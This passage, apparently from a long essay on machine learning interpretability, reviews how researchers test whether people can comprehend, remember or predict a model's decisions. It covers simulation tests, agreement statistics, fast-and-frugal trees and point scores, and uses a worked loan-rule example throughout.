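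Suppose Ruth and Omar are the whole population, and the test has one applicant of each of the eight kinds. Ruth gets all eight right and Omar gets five, so *C* = (1 + 0.625)/2, or about 0.81. This average isn't close to either person's score, so a researcher should also report the spread of scores. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar split in a group that averaged 69% on a two-way prediction task. Some people scored high, and others scored near the 50% expected from guessing.

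Inspection time, *T*(*S*, *P*), is the mean time that people spend studying the program before they apply it. It complements *C*, because two programs can have the same *C* even if people need a minute to study one and an hour to study the other.

### Taking the program away

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their test on school reading tests. In their example, pupils read that people long thought chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after man, but that dolphins may be cleverer. The pupils then have to name the animals that people think may be the cleverest. A test on a program works similarly. In one of their programs, a relation *p* holds between two people if the first is a parent of someone who is a parent of the second. The program never uses the word "parent"; it uses the label *p1*, which it defines as being someone's father or mother. A person might be asked whether *p* holds between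 John and Harry, given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. They can reach "yes" by following the program line by line or by noticing that *p* means "grandparent". Both methods earn the same score, so Muggleton and colleagues also recorded whether people could give the program a suitable name.

The words "without further sight" make it possible to test whether someone carries a model. With the card in view, Ruth could score 100% by rereading it for every applicant. Without it, she has to decide new cases from memory. But an auditor who scores 60% without the card may have forgotten the rule or may never have understood it. If the same auditor scored 100% with the card an hour earlier, forgetting is the better explanation.

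Researchers can easily fail to meet this condition. In the 2018 trials, the page with the first question showed the program again. The definition also includes a measure of study time but not of the time between studying and answering. Someone can remember three questions for a minute by repeating them under their breath, so a test of comprehension in the strict sense needs a delay, and the researcher should report its length.

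### Working through a model on paper

A better-known standard, from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), lets the person consult the model. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This standard is easier to meet than the 2018 definition in that the person doesn't have to remember anything, but harder in that they have to go through the calculations. Under *C*(*S*, *P*), anyone who reaches the right output by a shortcut gets full marks.

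Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits are tight enough for the ambiguity to span only several orders of magnitude. Even three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and almost 17 hours. He also points out that a model's size and the work of running it can differ widely. For example, a decision tree sorts cases by asking one question after another. If every case passes through ten yes-or-no questions and every answer leads to a different next question, the whole tree contains 1,023 questions. A person with the tree on paper needs only ten of them to decide a case, but a person without it needs to have learned all 1,023, because the next case could take any path. Taking the model away therefore changes the main source of difficulty from the number of questions per case to the total number in the tree.

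*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) timed people as they simulated models. The time rose with the number of operations, and simulating a neural network sometimes took more than 30 minutes. People answered "what if" questions about a change to the input much faster, which suggests that they were working out the effect of the change without running the whole model again.

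Other researchers don't test people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) secures simulatability by limiting the depth of its decision trees. This is sensible, but it doesn't show what a particular reader can do with the tree. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that simulatability had no set protocol. Its own survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured the gap between a person's estimate and the model's output. The gap is the better score when the output is a number, because it gives credit for a close estimate. A right-or-wrong score would give nothing to someone who predicts a house price of 290,000 when the model's output is 300,000.

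Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed forward and counterfactual simulation as experimental tasks in which people can see the explanation. In their counterfactual task, people say what must change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the change themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because they could produce more questions this way. Both versions of the counterfactual task are still used. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's version, while in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) people edit one of the facts to flip the prediction.

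Doshi-Velez and Kim classify these tasks as evaluation with real people on simplified tasks, as distinct from testing experts on the real job or scoring a model by a formal property without involving people. They accept a formal property, such as tree depth, as a substitute once experiments on people have validated it.

### Choices in designing a test

An explanation that stays in view during the test can reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal found this problem with LIME, a method that explains one output of an opaque model by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. A LIME explanation includes the predicted output, so a person who sees it beside the case can just copy it. In their forward test, people therefore studied 16 explained examples and then predicted the outputs for different cases without looking back at the examples. Some complained that they couldn't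 retain what they had learned, even for that short time.

In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, people could see the explanation of the original case while they predicted the changed one. One method, which justifies an output by pointing to a similar known case, raised accuracy in this test by about 9.5 percentage points. In the forward test, accuracy with the same method fell by 2.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them beside the input. If so, a study that kept the explanations in view throughout would not reveal that people retained nothing from them.

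The researcher also has to choose a task for participants. Predicting outputs is quick to score, but with two possible outputs a guess is right half the time. It is harder to guess how to edit a case to flip the output. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with a missed payment, a high income and no guarantor, and changing only the missed payment would lead to approval. A random choice among the three facts succeeds one time in three, and Omar, who thinks the rule is about being able to pay, would probably suggest finding a guarantor. But one such question covers only one way of getting from refusal to approval, so a test needs several.

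Asking people to state the rule shows whether they have it in a form they can pass on. A further test is to have them teach it. Ruth explains the rule to her neighbour from memory, and the researcher tests the neighbour. If he scores 100%, she must have conveyed the whole procedure, unless he already knew it. If he scores badly, she may have forgotten part of the rule or explained it poorly, or he may not have paid attention, so this test is better at confirming comprehension than at ruling it out.

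Some tests let people decline to answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people judge whether an explanation implies any output for a changed case. Cases where it doesn't are dropped. Precision is the share of the remaining cases in which the person's prediction matches the model's output. Hase and Bansal make people answer every question, so that an explanation gets no special credit for covering only a few cases. If an explanation implies an output for 10 of 40 cases and people predict those 10 correctly, precision is 100%. If they also had to guess the other 30 and got half of them right, they would score 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The first figure describes how far people can rely on the explanation when it applies, and the second is closer to what the 2018 definition measures.

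Finally, the researcher needs to know how well people would do without the explanation. Muggleton and colleagues compare *C*(*S*, *E*), the accuracy of a group of people *S* after studying a set of examples *E*, with *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)), their accuracy after studying the program that a learning algorithm *M* produced from the same examples. The idea comes from Donald Michie, who in 1988 called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine could teach people its hypothesis and they then did better than people who had studied only the data.

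Hase and Bansal compare the same people before and after they see explanations, and so does *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). This keeps differences between individuals from affecting the comparison. But in Hase and Bansal's forward test, people saw the explanations while looking at the same 16 examples a second time, and a second look might help by itself. A control group that looked at the examples twice without explanations would show whether it does.

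### Forty loan applications

As an example of how to read a score, suppose a woman studies an explanation of a lender's model, then predicts the model's decisions on 40 new applications without looking at the explanation again. She predicts 30 approvals, and the model approves 28.

| | Model approves | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She predicts approval | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| She predicts refusal | 2 | 8 | 10 |
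| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

She and the model agree on 26 + 8 = 34 cases, or 85%. That sounds high, but someone who predicted approval every time would agree on 28 cases, or 70%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, makes an allowance for this. If her answers had nothing to do with the model's, the two would still both approve in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and both refuse in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that she covers:

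κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A person who always predicts approval has a kappa of zero, and so does a person who always predicts refusal. Omar and the person who always predicts refusal are both right about five of the eight kinds of applicant, but Omar's kappa is 0.25 because Omar's answers vary with something the lender uses.

Now suppose her score is typical of a group that received the explanation, and that a control group saw the same past decisions without it and agreed with the model on 75% of the new cases. The explanation then accounts for 10 of the 85 points. The comparison has to be between groups because 10 points on this test is only four applications, and one person whose true rate of agreement was 75% would match the model on 34 or more of the 40 by luck about one time in ten.

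A week later the group takes another test, with 40 new applications and the same share of approvals, and averages 65%. They would have scored higher by predicting approval every time, so whatever they understood on the day, they did not remember the rule well enough to use it. To find out whether the explanation still helped, the researcher would have to retest the control group too. If its score had fallen to 55%, the explanation would still have a 10-point benefit, even though neither group could predict the model's decisions reliably.

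### Agreeing with a model by knowing the answer

A person can also agree with a model without having learned anything about it. Suppose a model predicts whether borrowers will repay and is right 90% of the time. A loan officer who has never seen the model is also right 90% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the model's. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and they agree then too because there are only two possible answers. The officer's answers therefore match the model's in 82% of cases. Kappa does not correct for this kind of agreement. If half the borrowers repay, and the model and the officer each predict repayment half the time, chance agreement is 50% and his kappa is 0.64, slightly higher than that of the woman who had studied an explanation.

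Hase and Bansal remove this advantage by balancing the test cases. Suppose the model got 20 borrowers right and 20 wrong, and the officer is right about 18 in each group. He agrees with the model on 18 of the first 20. In the second group, being right means disagreeing with the model, so he agrees only on the two he gets wrong. His total is 20 out of 40, which is what coin flips would score on average. An officer who was right every time would also score 20, so only someone who can tell where the model goes wrong will do better.

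Hase and Bansal also balance the model's positive and negative outputs, so that each combination of output and correctness makes up a quarter of the test. A person who always gives the same answer then scores 50%, which deals with the problem in the lender's test as well.

Balancing the model's right and wrong outputs requires a large stock of cases to choose from, because a model that is right 90% of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 200 cases. The score also no longer shows how often a person would agree with the model in ordinary use. A researcher can recover that figure by reporting agreement separately for right and wrong outputs, then weighting the two by how often each occurs. The 2018 definition calls for random sampling, which is reasonable for a program like the grandparent rule, where the program itself determines the right answer. When the model can be wrong about the world,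 random sampling gives an advantage to people who already know the right answers.

Balancing also fails if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* when they used large language models in place of human participants, as some researchers now do to save money. Always giving the true answer on a balanced test would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing any explanations or examples of the model's outputs. They had only a description of the task and the names of the possible outputs. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the mistakes made by the model they were predicting (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). People can share a model's mistakes too. For example, the loan officer and the model might both approve a loan to a borrower with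 a good salary who is about to lose his job. A balanced test therefore still needs a control group.

One remedy is to hide the meaning of the outputs by labeling them "Class 1" and "Class 2", but an explanation can leak that meaning. Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only named the class behind each label, and it scored higher than every real method they compared it with. They recommend including such a baseline and testing extra cases that the model gets wrong. A language model is also an odd stand-in for a person in these tests, because it has the explanations in its prompt while it answers, so its score can't show what a person would remember.

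Baer and colleagues used an artificial task to avoid the influence of prior knowledge. Their 200 participants saw wavy line graphs. Each graph contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley. Participants had no prior opinions about such graphs, so those who consistently scored above 50% must have learned something about the rule. However, real users do have opinions about loans and illnesses, and the task can't show how those opinions would interact with an explanation.

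### Tests of looser understanding

Marta, the clerk who checks part numbers without knowing why, would get a perfect score on every test described so far that asks for outputs. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives a similar example of a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days. Anyone can apply this model, though it doesn't fit anything we know about weather. The paper uses "comprehensibility" for the ability to apply a model to new cases, much as Muggleton and colleagues do, and "justifiability" for how well the model fits what the user already knows.

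*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) makes a similar distinction for experts. A model is "explainable" if an expert understands its content and how to apply it, and "explained" only once the expert also accepts it in light of evidence and knowledge of the field. However, acceptance isn't a safe measure of understanding, because a doctor may reject a model when she understands why it gives bad advice.

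Why-questions test comprehension more directly. For the loan rule, a researcher might ask why a guarantor matters only when income is low. Transfer questions ask people to apply what they have learned to a new situation. For example, a researcher might ask which of the three questions would matter less if the lender started offering car loans and could take back the car. Omar could answer both kinds of question well despite his poor predictions, while Ruth might not be able to answer either.

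Spotting anomalies can test either outcome, depending on the anomaly. Suppose a fault makes the computer approve three applicants who have missed payments. Ruth will find them by running the rule, but Omar may not. If instead a typing error turns an income of 2,400 into 24,000, the rule correctly approves the application as typed, so running it won't reveal the error. To catch it, someone has to know what the income question is for and think that a person with that income would hardly need such a small loan.

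Answers in people's own words need human judges, who may disagree. Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI had used, and two coders sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and none. The coders agreed on 173 of 200 replies (86.5%), with a kappa of 0.745, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. On the simpler judgement of whether a reply described only the heatmap, they agreed on 97%, but kappa rose only to 0.841 because most replies fell into the same category and the coders would often have agreed by chance.

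Among the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully accurate, only 14 named the right pattern, while 31 named a wrong one and six named none. Some people in the study predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern. They may have used the right rule without being able to put it into words, as people do with grammar, or they may have used a different rule that usually gives the same answer. A good prediction score can't distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher could do so by adding cases on which the two rules disagree.

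Comprehension tests can also check whether people know what an explanation *can't* tell them. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who were reading explanations of a model that scored credit applications. They mostly read the charts correctly, but when they needed something a chart didn't show, they often made up an assumption and answered anyway. For example, one kind of curve showed how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed, and some people took it as evidence of how important that fact was. In an online study with 316 participants, Xuan and colleagues therefore measured separately whether people grasped the information in an explanation and whether they recognised conclusions that it didn't support. A simulation test that requires a prediction for every case doesn't let people answer that they can't tell from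 the explanation.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Simulation tests can also mislead researchers about which explanations will help in practice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a prediction task with the decision it was meant to represent. In the prediction task, 183 people saw photographs of 24 plates of food and were told how much fat each contained. They predicted whether a simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, would judge the fat content to be above a given level. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of plates the AI treated as similar, and for the other half it was a list of ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with either kind of explanation, so the test gave no reason to prefer one.

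Another 102 people then judged the fat content for themselves. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, those with its recommendations 68%, and those with recommendations and explanations 74%. When the AI was right, both kinds of explanation worked about equally well. When it was wrong, people who saw similar plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. The prediction task had not revealed this difference, which would matter most to someone relying on the AI. People's preference between the two explanations also reversed between tasks. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

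They think effort explains the mismatch. Someone predicting the AI has to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can just glance at the recommendation. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, preferences looked more like those in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made people attend to the explanations. Researchers should probably ask why-questions after the prediction test, because asking them earlier may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

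These experiments are weaker evidence about comprehension in the strict sense. The explanations stayed in view and changed with every plate, so participants had no fixed rule to learn. Someone who had memorized a rule might use it even in a hurry, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test that.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an AI well may not lead to better decisions, but they call it a minimal requirement because explanations that can't help people predict an AI under controlled conditions are unlikely to help them decide. The food experiments give some reason to doubt this. When the explanations were wrong, people predicted only about 40% of the AI's answers, but a person who sees that the AI has mistaken churros for sweet potato fries can reject its advice without being able to predict what it will do next.

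Later comparisons have not produced a single best measure. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which Kares and colleagues compared three methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model. Self-ratings, tests of what people could do and computed scores disagreed about which method was best. Baer and colleagues also identify a problem with three experiments that measured how well people performed with an AI's help when given correct or incorrect explanations. Wrong explanations made performance worse, but the experiments can't show whether people misunderstood the model or only changed how much they relied on it.

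## Which transparent models can people hold in their heads?

Ruth could still apply the loan rule a week after she last saw it, but hardly anyone could remember a rule with two hundred questions. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people. They could predict how a large language model would rank social media posts, but did little better than chance with an algorithm that only counted commas. This suggests that something other than length matters at least as much.

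They propose that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes easily to mind in the setting where people meet it. Users of social media readily think of likes, but not of commas.
- **Compact:** people can treat what the algorithm does as a single concept. Likes, views and reposts together can pass as "engagement", but no familiar concept covers likes minus toxicity plus recency.
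- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. A ranking by humour fails for anyone who finds different things funny.

Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without being told how the algorithm worked, they practised guessing which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback after each guess, and then took a test without feedback. Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. One favoured the posts with the most likes, and the other four favoured the most recent, the most toxic, the most factual in presentation and the best written, respectively. The language model GPT-4o scored the last two qualities. Participants averaged 85% on these five algorithms and 54% on the other twenty, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty. Meeting only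 one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference to accuracy.

The gap is large, but the study's design partly builds in the need for alignment. Popowski and colleagues made some algorithms unaligned by adding unpredictable random noise. They also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and they tested only one setting.

A high score in this test did not require knowing the algorithm. Only 133 people described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of them had seen one of the five predictable algorithms. One woman put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm compared likes, reposts and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got almost everything right by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. Even someone who correctly answered "it picks the best-written posts" was relying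 on their own taste in prose rather than GPT-4o's calculations.

People can read a transparent model's idea instead of having to discover it. Anyone who knows that the algorithm counts commas can count them too. Popowski and colleagues found that people who had identified the algorithm exactly averaged 97.5%, so applying the right idea was rarely the problem. The remaining difficulty is compressing the model into something manageable without changing it. Omar's "it looks at whether you can pay" is available and compact, but it predicts a different decision from the lender's for three of the eight kinds of applicant. Many participants made a similar compromise. When the algorithm ignored likes, views and other engagement, 44% of people still thought it used them.

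### What makes a model slow or hard to follow

Earlier experiments gave people the model to read and varied its form. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked 51 business students to apply credit-scoring models presented as decision tables, decision trees or lists of rules, including rules that contained weighted sums. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and did worse on all three measures when the models were larger. A table helps because each combination of answers has its own column, with the decision at the bottom. The loan rule would need four columns: a missed payment; a clean record with a high income; a clean record with a low income and a guarantor; and a clean record with a low income and no guarantor. This layout makes it easy to look up a decision, which suited the students because they had the models in front of them. Someone who has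 to remember the rule may find three questions in order easier than four combinations.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest for people to follow. They recruited 600 people for six experiments, all about imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. A computer recommended food to an alien in three of the experiments and medicine in the other three. Participants saw the facts of the case, a set of rules and the recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

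The rule sets had two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added three to four seconds to the time taken to answer correctly, so a ten-line set took about half a minute longer than a two-line one. Each extra term in a line's conclusion added less than two seconds, and each further repetition of the same condition across lines added a little over two. Each new concept added more, 8.4 seconds in the food experiment and 4.6 in the medical one. For example, one rule introduced the concept "windy" for an alien who was coughing or checking the news, and a later rule gave the foods for windy conditions.

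Narayanan and colleagues expected that defining a term such as "windy" would save time compared with writing out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it applied. The definitions slowed people down by 15 seconds in the food experiment and 12 in the medical one, and people liked them less. Much of the delay may be due to the added length. The rule sets introduced three concepts on average, and if each definition took up a line, the extra lines alone would account for about ten seconds. "Windy" was also an arbitrary label, and a definition may work better when it matches a concept people already have. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes sped up simulation.

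Accuracy changed much less than response time. In the medical experiments, it fell slightly as the rules got longer but rose slightly with the number of new concepts, perhaps because people slowed down and took more care. The analysis left out 148 people, nearly all because they had failed practice questions. These people might have made more mistakes with the harder rules. Lage and colleagues (2019) later extended this work to tasks in which people predicted an output or reasoned about a changed input, and found similar patterns.

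People could see the rules in all these experiments, so the times don't measure which rules are easiest to remember. A definition that slows readers down might still help them remember a rule, because it replaces several items with one.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) timed 1,000 people as they worked by hand through decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. (A logistic regression adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability.) People were more accurate with trees and regressions than with networks, and accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose. This is compatible with the finding that people can predict a huge language model, because the tasks were different. Slack and colleagues' participants had to do the model's own arithmetic, so every operation was another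 chance to make a mistake, while the people who predicted GPT-4o's rankings used a concept of their own instead.

### Why people who could run a model missed its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) varied a model's size and its visibility independently. They showed people apartments on New York's Upper West Side and a model that predicted the selling prices. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half of the people with each version could see the coefficients, the numbers by which the model multiplied each feature, and the other half saw only the features and the prediction. A fifth group had no model.

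The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After some practice, they guessed what price the model would predict for each new apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. Seeing the coefficients of the eight-feature model did not bring the same benefit, as one would expect if people need a compact model. People did not follow the model's advice more closely when they could see how it worked.

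The model badly mispriced the unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom but three bathrooms, which it priced too high. People who could see the model's coefficients were the worst at correcting these mistakes. Those who saw only the features and the prediction moved further from the model's price and closer to a sensible one.

A made-up formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model calculates an apartment's price as $1,000 per square foot plus $300,000 per bathroom. A 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms then comes to $1.6 million, which a buyer can easily check. To see that the price is wrong, the buyer has to consider whether anyone would pay $300,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom home. The formula doesn't include bedrooms, so working through it doesn't prompt that question. Doing the sum correctly may also make the result feel justified.

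Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the coefficients were overloaded with information and paid less attention to the apartment. In a later experiment, the researchers pointed out the unusual features, and people who could see the model then did about as well as the others. This suggests that they knew enough to spot the mistakes but weren't using that knowledge. Popowski and colleagues say that detecting an algorithm's errors often requires knowing how it works inside, but the apartment experiments show that displaying its inner workings can also make those errors harder to detect.

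### Models built for memory

Some researchers design models that people can use without a computer. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and three co-authors call a model transparent to a group of users if those people can "understand, memorize, teach, and apply" it. They credit this definition to their 2020 book *Classification in the Wild*. By this standard, a lending rule with two hundred questions is not transparent, even if the lender publishes it in full.

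Memorising and applying together amount to comprehension in the strict sense. It is less clear how much "understand" adds, because Gigerenzer and his co-authors say that the standard covers only how a model is formulated, not how anyone discovered or derived it. Their simplest example is a rule that predicts this week's share of doctor visits due to flu will equal last week's. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with Google Flu Trends, a secret algorithm based on people's online searches. From 2007 to 2015 the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's algorithm by 0.38. Anyone can learn the rule in seconds without learning anything about how flu spreads.

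A *fast-and-frugal tree* is a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the process. One answer to each question gives a decision, and the other leads to the next question, until the last question gives a decision either way. The loan rule has this form. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe one for sorting heart attack patients into high and low risk:

1. Did the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) stay above 91 for the first 24 hours? If not, high risk.
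2. Otherwise, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, low risk.
3. Otherwise, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat that keeps its normal rhythm? If so, high risk; if not, low risk.

For a 70-year-old whose lowest blood pressure reading was 104 and who has no tachycardia, the answers are yes, yes and no, so the tree classifies her as low risk. It classifies a 50-year-old whose blood pressure dropped to 88 as high risk after one question. The tree doesn't account for how far a patient is from each threshold, and it doesn't check whether a 60-year-old with good blood pressure has tachycardia.

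To run this tree from memory, a doctor needs the three questions, their order and the answer to each that ends the questioning. The order matters because if she asked about age first, she would put the 50-year-old with a reading of 88 at low risk. But the list grows slowly. A fast-and-frugal tree that asks at most ten questions about any patient contains only those ten, whereas a full decision tree of the same depth contains 1,023.

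According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, doctors widely use fast-and-frugal trees and other simple bedside rules, but reject regression models because they do not understand them. The Harding Center's *Simple Decision Trees (fast-and-frugal trees, FFT)* compares the trees to ordered checklists and includes one for detecting depressed mood in women.

Simple trees lose surprisingly little accuracy compared with larger ones. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas) reports a comparison on 64 classification tasks. Fast-and-frugal trees were wrong in 20.9% of cases on average, against 20.4% for CART, a standard method for building larger decision trees. CART did better on the easier tasks and the simple trees on the harder ones. Because these are averages, a hospital would still have to check how much accuracy it would lose on its own patients by using a simple tree.

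There is less evidence about whether people remember the trees. Rebitschek (2024), in *Boosting Consumers*, describes a tree with four questions that helps readers tell news from opinion. The developers started with 86 possible clues, dropped those that ordinary readers could not check, and narrowed down the rest using statistical tests and experts' advice. In an evaluation with 204 people, the tree raised the share of texts classified correctly from 74% to 78%. Of those who applied it to 20 texts, 85% could remember all of its clues after a short delay. This is encouraging, but people who remember the clues may not remember their order or which answers end the process, and remembering them after a short delay is much easier than after a week.

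### Point scores

A *point score* assigns a few whole numbers to the facts of a case and compares the total with a threshold. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) describes one that predicts whether a US defendant will fail to appear in court. Researchers used statistical methods to choose the most useful of 64 available facts, estimated a weight for each, and rounded the weights to whole numbers. The resulting score uses only two facts, age and earlier failures to appear. Defendants get three points if they are under 21, two if they are 21 to 30, one if they are 31 to 50, and none if they are older. One earlier failure to appear adds two points, and two or more add three. If the total is above 3.5, the judge asks for bail money, and otherwise releases the defendant without it.

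A 25-year-old who has never failed to appear in court scores two points and is released without bail, but one earlier failure would raise his score to four and he would need bail. In tests on court records, this score matched complex models that used all 64 facts and did better than human judges.

Rounding helps because people remember round numbers better. Gigerenzer describes an experiment in which some people read that a university had admitted 28,752 transfer students, and others read 30,000. The people who had read the rounded figure later recalled numbers closer to 28,752 than the people who had read the exact figure did.

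A judge could make the court score even easier to carry by working out its consequences:

| Age | Points for age | Earlier failures that lead to bail |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | One or more |
| 21–30 | 2 | One or more |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more |
| 51 and over | 0 | Never |

She can now forget the points. Up to age 30, one missed court date leads to bail; from 31 to 50, it takes two; after 50, the defendant is always released without bail. This short version gives the same decision in every case. It also makes it easier to notice that, oddly, a 55-year-old who has missed court ten times needs no bail. But if the court lowered the threshold to 2.5, the short version would no longer work, while a colleague who had learned the points could just apply the new threshold. The version that is easiest to remember is therefore not always the best one for adapting the model.

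### When a readable model is still too much

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehensibility but not sufficient. Their main example is a very large decision tree. A person can read every question in it but can't take in the whole. They also describe a short weighted sum whose inputs are numbers that another program has computed from the data. A reader could memorise the sum but couldn't work out what the inputs mean.

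Readers can also misinterpret a transparent model. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the fact in the first question as the most important. It is not always the most important. A tree's first question might be whether an applicant is employed, even though income determines nearly all its decisions. Sokol and Vogt conclude that a person or program has to reason about a transparent model before it becomes an explanation, and that the result depends on what the reader already knows.

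One suggestion for a large tree is to show only the relevant part. A refused applicant can follow the path that led to the refusal, or look at a neighbouring path to see what change would have led to approval. Such an excerpt is faithful to the model but covers only a few cases, so someone who memorised it would still not comprehend the whole tree.

Whether comprehensibility requires transparency depends on what "comprehensibility" means. People predicted GPT-4o's rankings well without seeing how it worked, so they didn't need transparency for that. Sokol and Vogt are very nearly right that people need transparency to reproduce a model's decision process, though a few people did work out the comma algorithm from examples alone.

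They explain the limit on size by working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items, give or take two. People can still learn a rule with more than nine questions, because they keep much longer things in long-term memory, such as songs and multiplication tables. Working memory matters most while a person is running the model. With a fast-and-frugal tree, the doctor needs to keep only the current question in mind, since earlier answers no longer matter once she has moved on. With a point score, she also has to keep a running total. An eight-feature price formula requires a person to keep track of a running total, the next coefficient and the result of a multiplication at the same time.

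What counts as one item varies from person to person. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who sees only letters, but three to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists call these groups *chunks*. In a classic study that Popowski and colleagues cite, expert chess players could reconstruct a position after a brief look much better than novices, because they saw familiar groups of pieces where novices saw separate ones. Likewise, a doctor may remember a cluster of symptoms as a single disorder, while her patient has to learn each symptom separately. Sokol and Vogt add that people form new chunks through repeated exposure, so someone may be able to hold a model in their head after a month of using it, even if it was too large at first.

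## Do explanations help people predict an opaque model?

No one can remember the millions of numbers in a large neural network, even with the practice and familiar chunks that help a doctor remember a short list of questions. If the lender decides with such a network, Ruth can't learn the procedure itself, so an explanation has to give her something much smaller that still lets her predict what the network will do. Researchers have run controlled tests of many kinds of explanation since 2020, and most helped people little or not at all. The clearest successes came when the explanation gave people a simple pattern to remember.

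### What people see

A *feature importance score* measures how much one fact about a case contributed to the output. One way to get it is to change the fact and measure how the output changes. Suppose the lender's network makes the same decisions as the three-question rule, and an applicant has a clean record, a high income and a guarantor. If we lower her income, the network still approves her because of the guarantor. If we remove the guarantor instead, it still approves her because of her income. Both facts score zero, although the network would refuse her if she had neither. Shapley methods avoid this problem by averaging each fact's effect over different combinations of the other facts. They would give her income and her guarantor equal scores above zero.

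For text and images, researchers usually show such scores as highlights, with stronger colour on the words or regions that affected the output more. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlighting single words can hide connections between them. When a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney, the name may matter only because it also appears in the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs or groups of words. Highlights also don't show what it was about a word or region that affected the output.

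A *prototype* is a known case that a model treats as similar to the new one. In Hase and Bansal's version, a neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for its stored cases, and gives the output of the closest one. One film review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The closest stored review called a different film not great but "perfectly acceptable". A reader can see the resemblance, but the network's measure of similarity needn't match a person's.

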